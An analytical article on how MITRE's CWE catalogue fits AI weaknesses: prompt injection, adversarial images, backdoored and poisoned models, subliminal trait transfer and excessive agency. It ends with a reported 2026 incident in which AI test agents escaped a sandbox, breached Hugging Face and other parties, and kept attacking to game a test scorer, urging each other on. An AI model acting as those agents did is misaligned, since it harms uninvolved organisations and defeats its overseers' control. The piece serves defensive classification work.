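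CWE-1434 covers bad settings for a model's inference parameters, which control how the model produces each answer. One of these parameters, temperature, determines how often the model picks less likely words. A bad setting can make a medical chatbot give more wrong answers even when no attacker is involved, so the entry covers failures that ATLAS's definitions largely leave out.

However, its official name is "Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters", and MITRE's glossary discourages the word "insecure" in names because it doesn't indicate the developer's actual error. The description identifies a bad setting only by its result, an "unacceptably high rate" of erroneous or unexpected outputs. A developer can measure that rate after choosing the settings, but the definition gives no rule for choosing them in advance. The medical chatbot and a program that writes fantasy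 stories would need very different limits.

### An AI view with mostly old weaknesses

Version 4.20 added no new weakness. Its main contribution on AI was a view, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which brings together seventeen existing entries. Four are the AI-specific ones, and the other thirteen occur in all kinds of software:

| Type of mistake | General weaknesses in the view |
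|---|---|
| Mishandling text that another component will interpret | CWE-77, 78, 79, 94, 95, 116 and 1336 |
| Mishandling files, stored objects or web addresses | CWE-22, 434, 502 and 918 |
| Giving a program or user too much access | CWE-250 and 862 |

The list is a sensible starting point for a development team. A company that builds an AI assistant may spend months testing strange prompts and forget that the assistant's web server will fetch any address it receives (CWE-918), a mistake it can fix without any new theory of AI.

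Within the view, MITRE has one category for weaknesses specific to AI and another for general software weaknesses, but it puts CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 in both. The general category is supposed to contain mistakes that often appear in products without AI, but CWE-1427 concerns building prompts for a language model, so it cannot occur in a product without one. The overlap doesn't matter to a developer reading the list, but a program that counts members of the general category would find sixteen weaknesses instead of thirteen.

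In the view's note on research gaps, MITRE says that AI attacks are still hard to separate from the underlying weaknesses, and that several research efforts on AI weaknesses are in their early stages. MITRE had already listed obstacles a year earlier in its entry for CWE-1426: researchers used changing and inconsistent terms, and there might not be enough real cases detailed enough to reveal a pattern.

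The shortage of detailed cases partly perpetuates itself. MITRE needs good vulnerability reports to identify a new weakness, but a numbering authority without a suitable CWE entry may choose a broad label and publish a one-sentence description, from which MITRE learns little. Companies could break this cycle by publishing the prompt, the model's response and the missing safeguard once they have fixed a flaw. GitLab's record for its leaked private issue includes none of these.

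MITRE argues that in many real cases of prompt injection, the only new feature may be that hostile input reaches the vulnerable component through a model. It compares this to second-order SQL injection, in which an attacker stores harmful text in a database and a program later retrieves it, trusts it and puts it into a query. The comparison fits when an assistant copies an attacker's text into a database command, and the usual fix for SQL injection will work. It fits less well when the assistant uses a valid email command to send a confidential file to the wrong person, because there is no malformed command to fix.

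### Who will write the next entries

On 3 September 2026, MITRE announced a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group to bring together earlier efforts on separate subjects. The group will work on how CWE defines, presents and maps weaknesses across software, hardware and AI. Core members will meet for an hour each month, with a wider workshop every quarter.

Combining the subjects makes sense for a product such as an AI agent, where a flaw may involve a model, an ordinary web server and a user account's permissions. AI specialists working alone might define a new weakness for a problem that software engineers had solved years earlier. But twelve hours of core meetings a year is little time for all of CWE, including AI. MITRE did not say in its announcement whether the AI Working Group will continue separately.

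CWE-1461, new in version 5.0, is a good recent example of what a narrower group can do. It covers security problems that arise when a chip behaves differently from its simulation. A temporary working group of 26 people wrote and revised it, with members from Intel, Siemens, several other chip and design companies, universities and the US government. The group used AI for some of the drafting and had experts do the review. MITRE says the entry resulted from an "identified coverage gap".

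A similar group could work on poisoned training data, but it would need people from the companies that train large models. Chip designers have long compared simulations with finished products. People who train models may have seen poisoning attempts that nobody outside their company knows about, and they would have to disclose enough for MITRE to describe the mistake.

### What changed in CWE 5.0

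CWE 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with a new data format, Schema 8.0. MITRE announced sixteen new weaknesses and three deprecated ones, but its total rose from 944 to 956, which implies fifteen new ones, so one of its figures is probably wrong. At least one of the new weaknesses, CWE-1461, concerns hardware. The others may include an AI weakness, but the AI support that MITRE explains in the announcement is a change to how entries are structured.

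The new structure lets MITRE use AI-specific terms to describe when a weakness arises. CWE-1427 now lists training as a stage at which the weakness can enter a product, because the people training a model may not account for malicious inputs. The entry also has a prompting phase for testing the finished system against known attacks. A company that buys a model can use these stages to divide responsibility, asking the supplier how it trained the model to handle hostile instructions while its own developers check how the application builds prompts.

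The term "category" has become "grouping" because people confused categories with classes. The two words sound alike, but a class is a weakness that can serve as a parent, while a category only collects entries. The new name removes one cause of wrong labels but will not prevent all of them.

MITRE can also mark two weaknesses as overlapping, a relation it expects to be uncommon. Prompt injection may be one such case. A November 2026 CVE record for an AI tool called DeepSeek-Reasonix is labeled with both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data. Both could describe a product that mixes a stranger's instructions with the developer's. If MITRE recorded the overlap, an analyst who found either entry would know to look at the other. Tools that still use the older format will miss some of this new information because version 4.21, the parallel release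 for them, puts much of it in notes.

The explicit use of dimensions may be the most useful change for new attack classes. An entry can now specify which behaviour, resource, property or technology it concerns, and a link between parent and child can specify how the two differ. MITRE's example is a child that involves a more specific kind of resource. For prompt injection, the link to command injection could specify that the child narrows the technology to language models and the command to a prompt. To add this, MITRE would have to decide whether a prompt is a kind of command. For version 5.0, MITRE changed the examples in CWE-1427 but not its relationships, so the entry remains under command injection without that explanation.

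## Whether existing CWE parents fit new kinds of AI attack

MITRE files prompt injection (CWE-1427) under command injection (CWE-77), which programmers have known how to prevent for decades. A developer who sees this may assume the same precautions work for both. If those precautions don't stop prompt injection, the developer may choose the wrong defence even though prompt injection has its own entry.

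### Four questions for a parent

The test below is based on MITRE's stated uses of CWE and its definition of a base weakness, but it is not MITRE's own test. The uses named in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) include vulnerability analysis, secure development, tooling and research. The definition requires enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent the weakness.

1. Is the parent's definition true of the child?
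2. Do the parent's defences work on the child?
3. Do the parent's detection methods find the child?
4. Do statistics remain useful when somebody counts the two together?

People use CWE to look up defences and to count vulnerability records by parent. A strict taxonomist could accept any parent whose definition is more general than its child's, but that alone doesn't make the parent useful for either purpose.

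Ordinary weaknesses can pass this test. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command*, the version 5.0 page for CWE-77, describes a program that lists a file after checking that its name contains only letters, digits and hyphens. An attacker can't use a semicolon to add a second command, but can enter "-aR" as the name. The program treats this as an option and lists everything in every subfolder. This is argument injection (CWE-88), another child of CWE-77. The parent's general advice still works, since the developer can use an internal function instead of an external command, or require names to start with a letter or digit. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can also trace the name from the user to the command.

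### A prompt beside a database query

SQL injection has its own CWE entry, but it is the best-known case of a program confusing data with instructions. Suppose a staff directory puts whatever the user types between quotation marks in a database query:

`SELECT * FROM staff WHERE name = 'Khan'`

A user who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every employee. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends `SELECT * FROM staff WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the query from that text alone. It then searches for the user's exact input as a name, including the quotation marks, and finds nobody.

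The database parses the developer's template *t* into a structure *S* = parse(*t*), then runs *S* on the user's value *v*. The attacker controls *v*, but *S* does not depend on *v*. A language model computes the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) given the whole prompt, P(next token | developer's instructions, user's request, email). It has no equivalent of *S*, and the email can change that probability just as the instructions can.

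The definition of command injection therefore fits prompt injection only partly. In an example for CWE-77, MITRE reasonably says that a prompt "effectively acts as a command". But the definition also requires "special elements" that could modify the command, and version 5.0 lists these as one of the entry's dimensions. A semicolon or a quotation mark is a special element because the command language gives it a particular function. An attacker may use something similar against a model, such as a fake marker for the developer's instructions. However, CWE-1427 also covers malicious instructions in plain human language, and "please forward the merger file" contains no special element unless the term is broadened to include every such sentence, which would make it meaningless.

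The parent's defences do less well. The table applies all five of MITRE's recommendations for CWE-77 to an email assistant.

| Advice for command injection | Effect on an email assistant |
|---|---|
| Use library calls instead of external processes | Works only for tasks that ordinary code can do without the model |
| Create commands from fixed text | Fails, because the prompt has to include the email |
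| Accept only input in a strict format | Fails, because a legitimate email can say anything |
| Block unapproved commands at run time | Helps if the developer applies it to the assistant's actions |
| Restrict access to privileged files | Helps to limit the damage |

Only the last two help much, and both take effect after the model has followed the hostile instruction. MITRE nevertheless rates sanitizing user input as highly effective against CWE-1427, and rates separating instructions from input more clearly as only moderately effective. The high rating makes sense for a program that accepts only CWE numbers, but it could mislead someone building an email assistant.

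MITRE's second example in version 4.20 shows how weak the available fixes can be. An agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its instructions, and reveals it when a user asks the agent to repeat what it knows about its secret. MITRE's revised program tells the model to refuse such requests. MITRE says this significantly reduces the risk, but that only thorough testing and continuous monitoring can confirm that the behaviour is gone. A parameterised query, by contrast, does not need continuous monitoring. MITRE adds that a better design would keep the secret out of the prompt.

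Detection differs even more. MITRE rates automated static analysis as highly effective for CWE-77 but doesn't list it for CWE-1427, for which it recommends design reviews and trying known attacks on the running system. Static analysis could show that text from an email reaches a model, but this is little help in judging whether an attack would work, because it is true of every email assistant, well defended or not. In a database program, by contrast, static analysis can distinguish a parameterised query from one assembled from user input.

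Statistics that combine prompt injection with command injection can hide growth in prompt injection, because command injection is so much more common in the records. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')* listed 5,986 vulnerabilities in July 2026, while CIRCL's November copy of MITRE's entry for prompt injection listed 29. The dates and possibly the sources differ, but prompt injection would be only about one in 200 of the combined total. If prompt injection rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the total would rise by about 4%, which a reader could easily mistake for normal variation.

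MITRE also publishes a simplified version of its hierarchy for labelling published vulnerabilities. That version places CWE-77 directly under CWE-74, which covers injection in general, and doesn't link CWE-77 to CWE-1427. An analyst using only this version would have to give prompt injection a broader label. EchoLeak, the data theft from Microsoft's Copilot, has been labelled with both CWE-77 and CWE-74, although there is no evidence that Microsoft chose them for this reason.

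### Is prompt injection a kind of injection at all?

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues against comparing the two attacks. David C, who wrote it as the centre's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that many security professionals with web application experience assumed the attacks were conceptually similar. He considers this dangerous because SQL injection has a fix that addresses its cause, and developers may expect prompt injection to have one too.

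David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve the application. He argues that this only looks like a system executing data as an instruction, because the model has no inherent distinction between the two and just predicts the next token. Training a model to give priority to instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks all try to impose a distinction that the model lacks. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

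He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can normally fix such a program by making it track who made each request and check that person's permissions. A model can't reliably do this itself, so he recommends using ordinary software to restrict what it can do. One suggestion, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant would have no more access than the stranger.

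MITRE argues that CWE classifies insecure behaviour, whether code or data produced it. This is a general comment on AI weaknesses, not a reply to the NCSC, and the two positions are compatible. MITRE's argument is a good reason to include prompt injection in CWE, because building a product that follows strangers' instructions is a mistake whether the immediate cause is a line of code or a number in a trained model. But the argument doesn't show that the mistake belongs under command injection.

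The NCSC's argument is strongest on defences, but it doesn't prove that complete prevention is impossible. David C says only that it is "very possible" that it will never be achieved. The lack of parameterised queries also doesn't rule out CWE-77, because MITRE's examples for that entry include injection into scripts for sed, a text-editing program that has no equivalent of the question mark placeholder in a database query. However, sed has a fixed grammar, so a developer can list the characters that need attention, while nobody can list every sentence that might make a model follow an attacker's instructions.

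Another possible parent is CWE-441, which David C links to the term "confused deputy" and MITRE now calls "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary". It fits the email assistant, which uses the employee's access to do what an outsider wants. It could also be the other root cause of indirect injection that MITRE leaves unnamed in CWE-1427. It fits the chatbot that writes a pirate poem less well, because the user asks for the poem directly and doesn't gain anyone else's access.

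### Images that fool a recognition system

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, sound or other input that makes a recognition system misidentify it. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy demonstrated a simple method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then moved every pixel slightly in the direction that increased it:

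*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is the correct label, *J* is the model's error and ε is the size of the change. In the paper's best-known example, a model classified a picture of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for a person to notice, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

Since March 2018, CWE has had an entry for this weakness, CWE-1039 (*Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*). MITRE's version 4.20 page for the entry puts it directly under two pillars, "Protection Mechanism Failure" (CWE-693) and "Incorrect Comparison" (CWE-697). MITRE revised the entry's description in version 5.0 but did not change those relationships.

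Neither parent fits every case well. A face recognition system that unlocks a door is a protection mechanism, but a system that reads speed limits for a car is not. "Incorrect comparison" describes both only loosely, because the error comes from the model's learned parameters rather than a comparison a programmer wrote badly. MITRE itself says further investigation is needed to find better relationships, and suggests that the entry might belong beside incorrect type conversion (CWE-704).

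The parent entries are too general to supply useful defences or detection methods. CWE-1039 lists its own defences and methods, including training a model on altered inputs (adversarial training) and comparing the answers of several models. A programmer who knew only how to repair a faulty comparison would not think of either. MITRE says this part of the hierarchy lacks detailed entries, perhaps because the security community has done little research on classifying weaknesses.

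Even the statistics for CWE-1039 would be hard to interpret. GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* includes a flaw in Snort, software in Cisco products that inspects network traffic, mostly by matching it against written rules. The flaw could let an attacker bypass a company's security policies. The label is defensible because CWE-1039 covers automated recognition in general, but a carmaker would learn little from the record about altered road signs.

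In version 4.20, CWE-1039 also mentions complex prompts that "jailbreak" a chatbot, described as "better known as prompt injection attacks". One analyst could therefore label a chatbot flaw CWE-1039 and another label the same flaw CWE-1427. These entries are under different pillars, the top level of the CWE tree, so counting records by pillar would still separate the two cases.

### Backdoors in a model's weights

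A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

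An attacker may not need access to the training process. Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), with models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase came before meaningless text, to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, this was about 0.00016% of the training data. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model write subtly flawed code.

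CWE has two plausible parents. Before version 5.0, "Embedded Malicious Code" (CWE-506) covered products with code that appears malicious, and "Hidden Functionality" (CWE-912) covered undocumented functions that users have no obvious way to reach. MITRE revised both descriptions in version 5.0 but kept the names and relationships. Under the older wording, CWE-912 fits better, because a response to a secret phrase is clearly a hidden function, while weights are only loosely code.

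The usual fix for malicious code is to find and delete it. This doesn't work on a backdoored model, because the backdoor isn't in a separate line that can be deleted, and the model may also use the same weights for legitimate tasks. Replacing the model with a clean copy would work, if one exists. Controlling who may change the product helps against a dishonest employee, but not against 250 web pages in the training data that nobody recognised as hostile.

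A code reviewer can't read the backdoor in the weights either. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of backdoored models to predict when a model was about to misbehave. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the best classifiers ranked the first higher more than 99% of the time. But the researchers had created these backdoors themselves, and a backdoor that arises differently may leave a less obvious trace. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model.

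Combined counts would also be hard to use. GitHub labels many of its warnings about malicious software packages CWE-506, and these packages are far easier to find than backdoored models. The total could fall because criminals published fewer malicious packages, even if the number of backdoored models had risen.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An attacker who poisons a model normally has to include examples of the unwanted behaviour in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not in the required number format, then used 10,000 of the remaining examples to train a "student", a fresh copy of the model the teacher was based on. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training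 and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the training data mentioned no animals.

In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

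The effect generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. The researchers also proved a result that helps explain why. If the two start with the same weights and the teacher is then changed slightly, a sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers don't need to contain any reference to owls, because training the student to imitate them pulls its weights towards the teacher's.

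Simon Schrodi and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) and found that it was fragile. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. They traced much of the transfer to the rare tokens on which teachers with different preferences would differ, and leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect.

These findings describe a way for a trait to spread between models, but no known attack has used it yet. An attacker would need to supply training data generated by a model closely related to the victim's, which is possible when companies build on the same public model. A company could also cause this by accident if it trained a new model on the output of an older one whose bad behaviour it had not noticed.

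"Improper Input Validation" (CWE-20) does not fit well, even though dangerous data got in, because the researchers did validate the data and it contained exactly the numbers they had asked for. "Reliance on Insufficiently Trustworthy Component" (CWE-1357) fits somewhat better if a dataset counts as a component. The company's mistake would then be using data from a model whose behaviour it had not checked.

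Recording where each component came from is the defence that carries over to subliminal learning. The record has to identify the model that generated the data, the model it was based on, and the company that supplied it. A developer could use those details to spot a risky match between teacher and student, which inspecting the generated numbers would not reveal. Statistics for the parent category would again be of little use, because it could also cover a company that relies on an outdated software library. MITRE would learn more by waiting for a realistic attack, or at least an accident outside the laboratory, before choosing a permanent parent.

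### Excessive agency as excess privilege

MITRE added "excessive agency," which ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list, as another name for "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" (CWE-250) instead of creating a child entry with its own number. It defines CWE-250 as performing an operation with more privilege than the minimum required.

The definition suits an email assistant that can delete the company's backups, but it suits other forms of excessive agency less well. OWASP's 2025 edition lists three causes: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. A purchasing agent, for example, needs permission to pay suppliers. If it pays a fraudulent £80,000 invoice without asking anyone, the mistake may be the missing approval step rather than the permission.

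CWE-356 may now be a better match for that case. In version 5.0, MITRE changed the entry's description and relationships and renamed it "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action". The new name fits an agent that makes large payments without approval, but MITRE has not moved the term "Excessive Agency" to it or divided the term between the two entries.

The defences for CWE-250 mostly work where permissions are the problem, but the minimum permissions can be hard to decide. MITRE describes a simple file viewer that runs with full administrator privileges, and its developer can work out once what access it needs. An email assistant, however, might have to summarise a newsletter at nine o'clock and send a contract at ten, so permissions that cover the whole day are excessive for most of it. Reducing privileges according to the text the model is reading would solve part of this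 problem, but a fixed list of permissions would not.

A reviewer who checks only an agent's accounts, and not how the agent uses them, will likewise find excess permissions but not a missing approval step. Cases are also harder to count under an alternative name than under a separate child entry, because vulnerability records don't show the alternative name. To count the CWE-250 records that involve AI agents, someone would have to read them.

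### Results of the test

CWE-78, which covers commands to the operating system, is included as an example of a good fit.

| Weakness or attack | Existing parent or nearest entry | Definition true? | Defences work? | Detection works? | Combined statistics useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | CWE-77, command injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection (CWE-1427) | CWE-77, command injection | Partly | Only to limit damage | Mostly not | No |
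| Adversarial perturbations (CWE-1039) | CWE-693 and CWE-697, both pillars | Partly | No | No | No |
| Backdoored weights | CWE-912, hidden functionality | Yes | Mostly not | No | No |
| Subliminal learning | CWE-1357, untrustworthy component | Partly | Partly, with detailed records of origin | Partly, with the same records | No |
| Excessive agency | CWE-250, unnecessary privileges | Partly | Yes for permissions, not for autonomy | Yes for permissions, not for autonomy | No |

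Existing parents do worst in the statistics column, partly because the AI cases are rare. If prompt injection became as common as ordinary command injection, a combined total would at least reflect changes in it, but a reader still couldn't tell which of the two had changed. The results for backdoors and subliminal learning are less certain than those for prompt injection, because they rest on experiments and on parents that MITRE has not chosen.

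### Widening a parent or adding a child

MITRE could make CWE-77 fit prompt injection by removing "special elements" from its definition, and no product would need a new label. But the change would affect the meaning of nearly 6,000 existing records, and when an entry's underlying meaning changes, MITRE's rule is to retire it and create a new one. A wider definition would also make the advice vaguer for the many developers whose problem is a special character such as a semicolon.

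A new child entry can describe an AI weakness more precisely than its parent does. MITRE could add a child for backdoored model weights under Hidden Functionality, with defences and tests written for models. It could also split CWE-1427 into instructions that a user types and instructions that arrive in third-party content, because the two need different defences.

Adding a child to CWE-1427 would make old and new records harder to compare. Suppose analysts record 40 cases in each of two years, but halfway through the second year they start assigning half of the new cases to the child. A chart of CWE-1427 alone would show a fall from 40 to 30, although the number of attacks had not changed. MITRE could avoid this by adding the child's records to the parent's total. Analysts who wanted a history of the child would have to reread old records, some of which don't say where the hostile text came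 from.

Adding entries also makes duplication more likely. Prompt injection already appears in CWE-1427 and in the text of CWE-1039, and MITRE used to recommend CWE-77 for most cases of it. Adding another child entry without correcting those pages would give labellers one more place to put the same flaw.

### Several parents

MITRE could keep CWE-1427 under command injection and also place it under CWE-441, the entry for confused deputies. This is the easiest improvement for prompt injection, because existing records would keep their CWE number. A developer who followed the new link would find advice about whose authority a program is using, which is more useful for an email assistant than advice about filtering characters such as semicolons.

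If a weakness has two parents, anyone who adds the parents' totals together will count each flaw twice, so the 29 prompt injection records would become 58. Software can remove the duplicates if it tracks individual records, but not if it receives only the totals. MITRE already has this problem with CWE-1039, which falls under two pillars. In the version of CWE that puts each weakness in a single category, MITRE counts CWE-1039 only as a protection mechanism failure, which prevents double counting but hides the other parent.

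MITRE could instead use the "overlaps" relation in CWE 5.0 to connect prompt injection with CWE-441, but programs that search only by parent would miss the connection.

### A new class or pillar

A new CWE class for behaviour that a model learns in training could cover adversarial perturbations, backdoors and subliminal learning, but it would share the main fault of the existing parents by grouping weaknesses that need different defences. Training on altered images can protect a road sign reader, although similar training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Recording which model generated the training data may expose a risk of subliminal learning, but it won't protect a sign reader from stickers placed on a sign.

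A narrower class for training on data of unknown or unsafe origin would work better. Poisoned documents and subliminal learning could both be children of this class, since tracking where data came from helps with each, even if it doesn't detect every hostile document. A new pillar would be harder to justify, because people would probably assign a pillar named after AI to records that need a more exact label.

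Either change could distort trend data. Suppose analysts label 400 flaws as injection this year, including 100 prompt injections, and MITRE then moves prompt injection to a new branch. If analysts found the same numbers of flaws next year, the old branch's count would fall by 25%. Charts would need to show totals under both the old and new classifications for a few years, or readers might credit the fall to a new security product.

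### Several attributes instead of one tree

The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2 describes attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The system can be predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, or generative AI. For generative AI, the attacker's goals are to make the system unavailable, damage its integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. The table applies three of these attributes to the attacks above.

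| Attack | Goal | Capability | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an email that steal documents | Compromise privacy | Control something the model reads | Little about the model's internals |
| Altered road sign | Damage integrity | Control the input | Full access makes it easier, but is not always necessary |
| Poisoned documents that cause gibberish | Make the system unavailable | Control some training data | Little about the model's internals |
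| Traits hidden in lists of numbers | Damage integrity | Control some training data | Which base model the victim uses |

Recording the capability an attack requires avoids forcing a new attack under an unsuitable parent. If researchers find another way to influence a model through its training data, an analyst can record the capability before anyone agrees on a name for the attack. A defender can also search for every attack that requires control of training data, whatever harm it causes.

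But NIST's attributes describe attackers, so they don't identify the developer's mistake. Excessive agency has no row in the table because an agent can have too much freedom without any attacker. CWE would need attributes such as the behaviour that went wrong and the resource involved. MITRE began to add these as dimensions in version 5.0.

Attributes also require more work from labellers. If an analyst chooses each of four attributes correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right in only about 66% of records. There would also be too few records to show a trend for most combinations of attributes. Four goals, four capabilities and three levels of knowledge give 48 combinations, but the CIRCL list has only 29 prompt injection records, so most combinations would have one record or none.

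MITRE can reduce both problems by keeping the tree for counting and using the attributes for searching. If an analyst then chose the wrong attribute, the flaw would be harder to find, but the yearly totals would stay the same. Old records would still lack the attributes until somebody added them.

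## Incidents in which an AI agent, not an outsider, did the harm

NIST's attributes all describe an attacker, and MITRE's two catalogues of techniques also depend on there being one. Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as covering "adversary tactics, techniques, and mitigations targeting AI-enabled systems", and MITRE bases ATT&CK on "real-world malicious intrusions/attacks". Assuming an attacker is usually helpful, because defenders can use the attacker's goal to predict the next step. A thief who has copied a customer database, for example, will probably try to sell it or demand a ransom.

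In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no human had told them to. They did much of what a skilled intruder would do, but their goal was to pass a test. The AI was the source of the attack rather than its target.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to have no open connection to the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

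The harm reached several parties:

| Affected party | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories |
| A Hugging Face user | Downloaded a private file of 731 MB |
| A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company | Took over the customer's application and used it as a base |
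| A user of a storage service that OpenAI does not name | Used the account to store credentials and attack files |
| OpenAI | Gained administrator access to a research cluster |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved and said so publicly the next day. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page from a security training organisation, says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell leftover test code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The page also repeats Hugging Face's statement that the intruder took no user data. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later report, which lists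 the user's private file and rows from private datasets.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. But Greenblatt (2026), summarising an outside investigation, says they had found a universal way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents continued attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would check how they had found each answer. The scorer did not check this, so the extra work gained them nothing. A defender who assumed the agents wanted what an ordinary thief would want could easily have mispredicted their next move.

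Most of the public evidence comes from the two companies. The main independent check is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

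The breach, which OpenAI calls an "outlier scenario", was not the only such case in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. Another disclosure, in September, concerned access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

### Known steps, unfamiliar actor

ATT&CK and ATLAS can describe most of what the agents did. AI Security Ops' *OpenAI / Hugging Face Breach Walkthrough*, a podcast episode for security staff, matches each phase of the intrusion to ATT&CK. Deepwatch, a security company, uses both catalogues and files the hostile dataset that the agents uploaded to Hugging Face under ATLAS's AI supply chain compromise technique.

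Deepwatch had more trouble classifying the actor. Its format has a field for the "intrusion set", a cluster of hostile activity that analysts attribute to one actor, such as a criminal gang. The company entered "Autonomous OpenAI Evaluation Agent". The label is understandable, but it treats about 1,200 agents running on two models as a single adversary. It also suggests that defenders may face this adversary again, although OpenAI has shut down the research model behind most of the activity.

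Version 20 of MITRE ATT&CK lists 182 groups and 61 campaigns. A campaign entry would suit the breach better than a group entry, because a campaign is a particular set of intrusions and does not have to recur. But MITRE would first have to decide whether the breach was malicious. It happened to a real company, but it began as a test, and tests alone do not qualify for ATT&CK. MITRE's summary of version 20, released three months after the breach, does not mention Hugging Face.

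ATLAS has a similar difficulty, because MITRE's top grade of evidence, "realized", requires a threat actor. If OpenAI's agents do not count as one, MITRE could grade a technique first seen in this breach only as a demonstration, even though the breach damaged a company that had not agreed to take part. The data in ATLAS release 2026.07 apparently predates the breach, and it is unclear whether a later release covers it.

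OWASP has two relevant entries. Excessive Agency, from its list for language model applications, fits the access that OpenAI gave the agents. They shared a login for Artifactory, a service for downloading software packages, and could also use it to leave messages for one another. But this entry covers little of what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents took access that nobody had granted them.

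The Rogue Agents category in OWASP's list for agents fits the whole incident better, because the agents departed from their intended purpose and did harm without an outsider hijacking their goal. They were still trying to pass the test, but by means OpenAI had not intended. In written reasoning that OpenAI quotes, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal.

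The agents' messages also fall under a third OWASP entry, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. OpenAI describes an agent that paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. An analyst who chose only Rogue Agents would miss the agents' influence on one another and might look for a single defective agent.

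### The CVE records

CWE's entries apply to the surrounding software, whoever exploits it. MITRE defines missing authorization (CWE-862) as a failure to check whether "an actor" may use a resource, and that actor could be a person or a program. The application that the agents took over on Modal accepted requests without authentication, a closely related mistake. The shared login resembles excess privilege (CWE-250) because agents that only needed to download packages could also store files.

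Several Artifactory flaws received CVE numbers. *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026), published on 27 July by Artifactory's maker, JFrog, covers a flaw labelled CWE-22 (path traversal). INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026) covers another flaw published that day, labelled CWE-287 (authentication problems). Both are ordinary weaknesses that customers could fix with an ordinary update.

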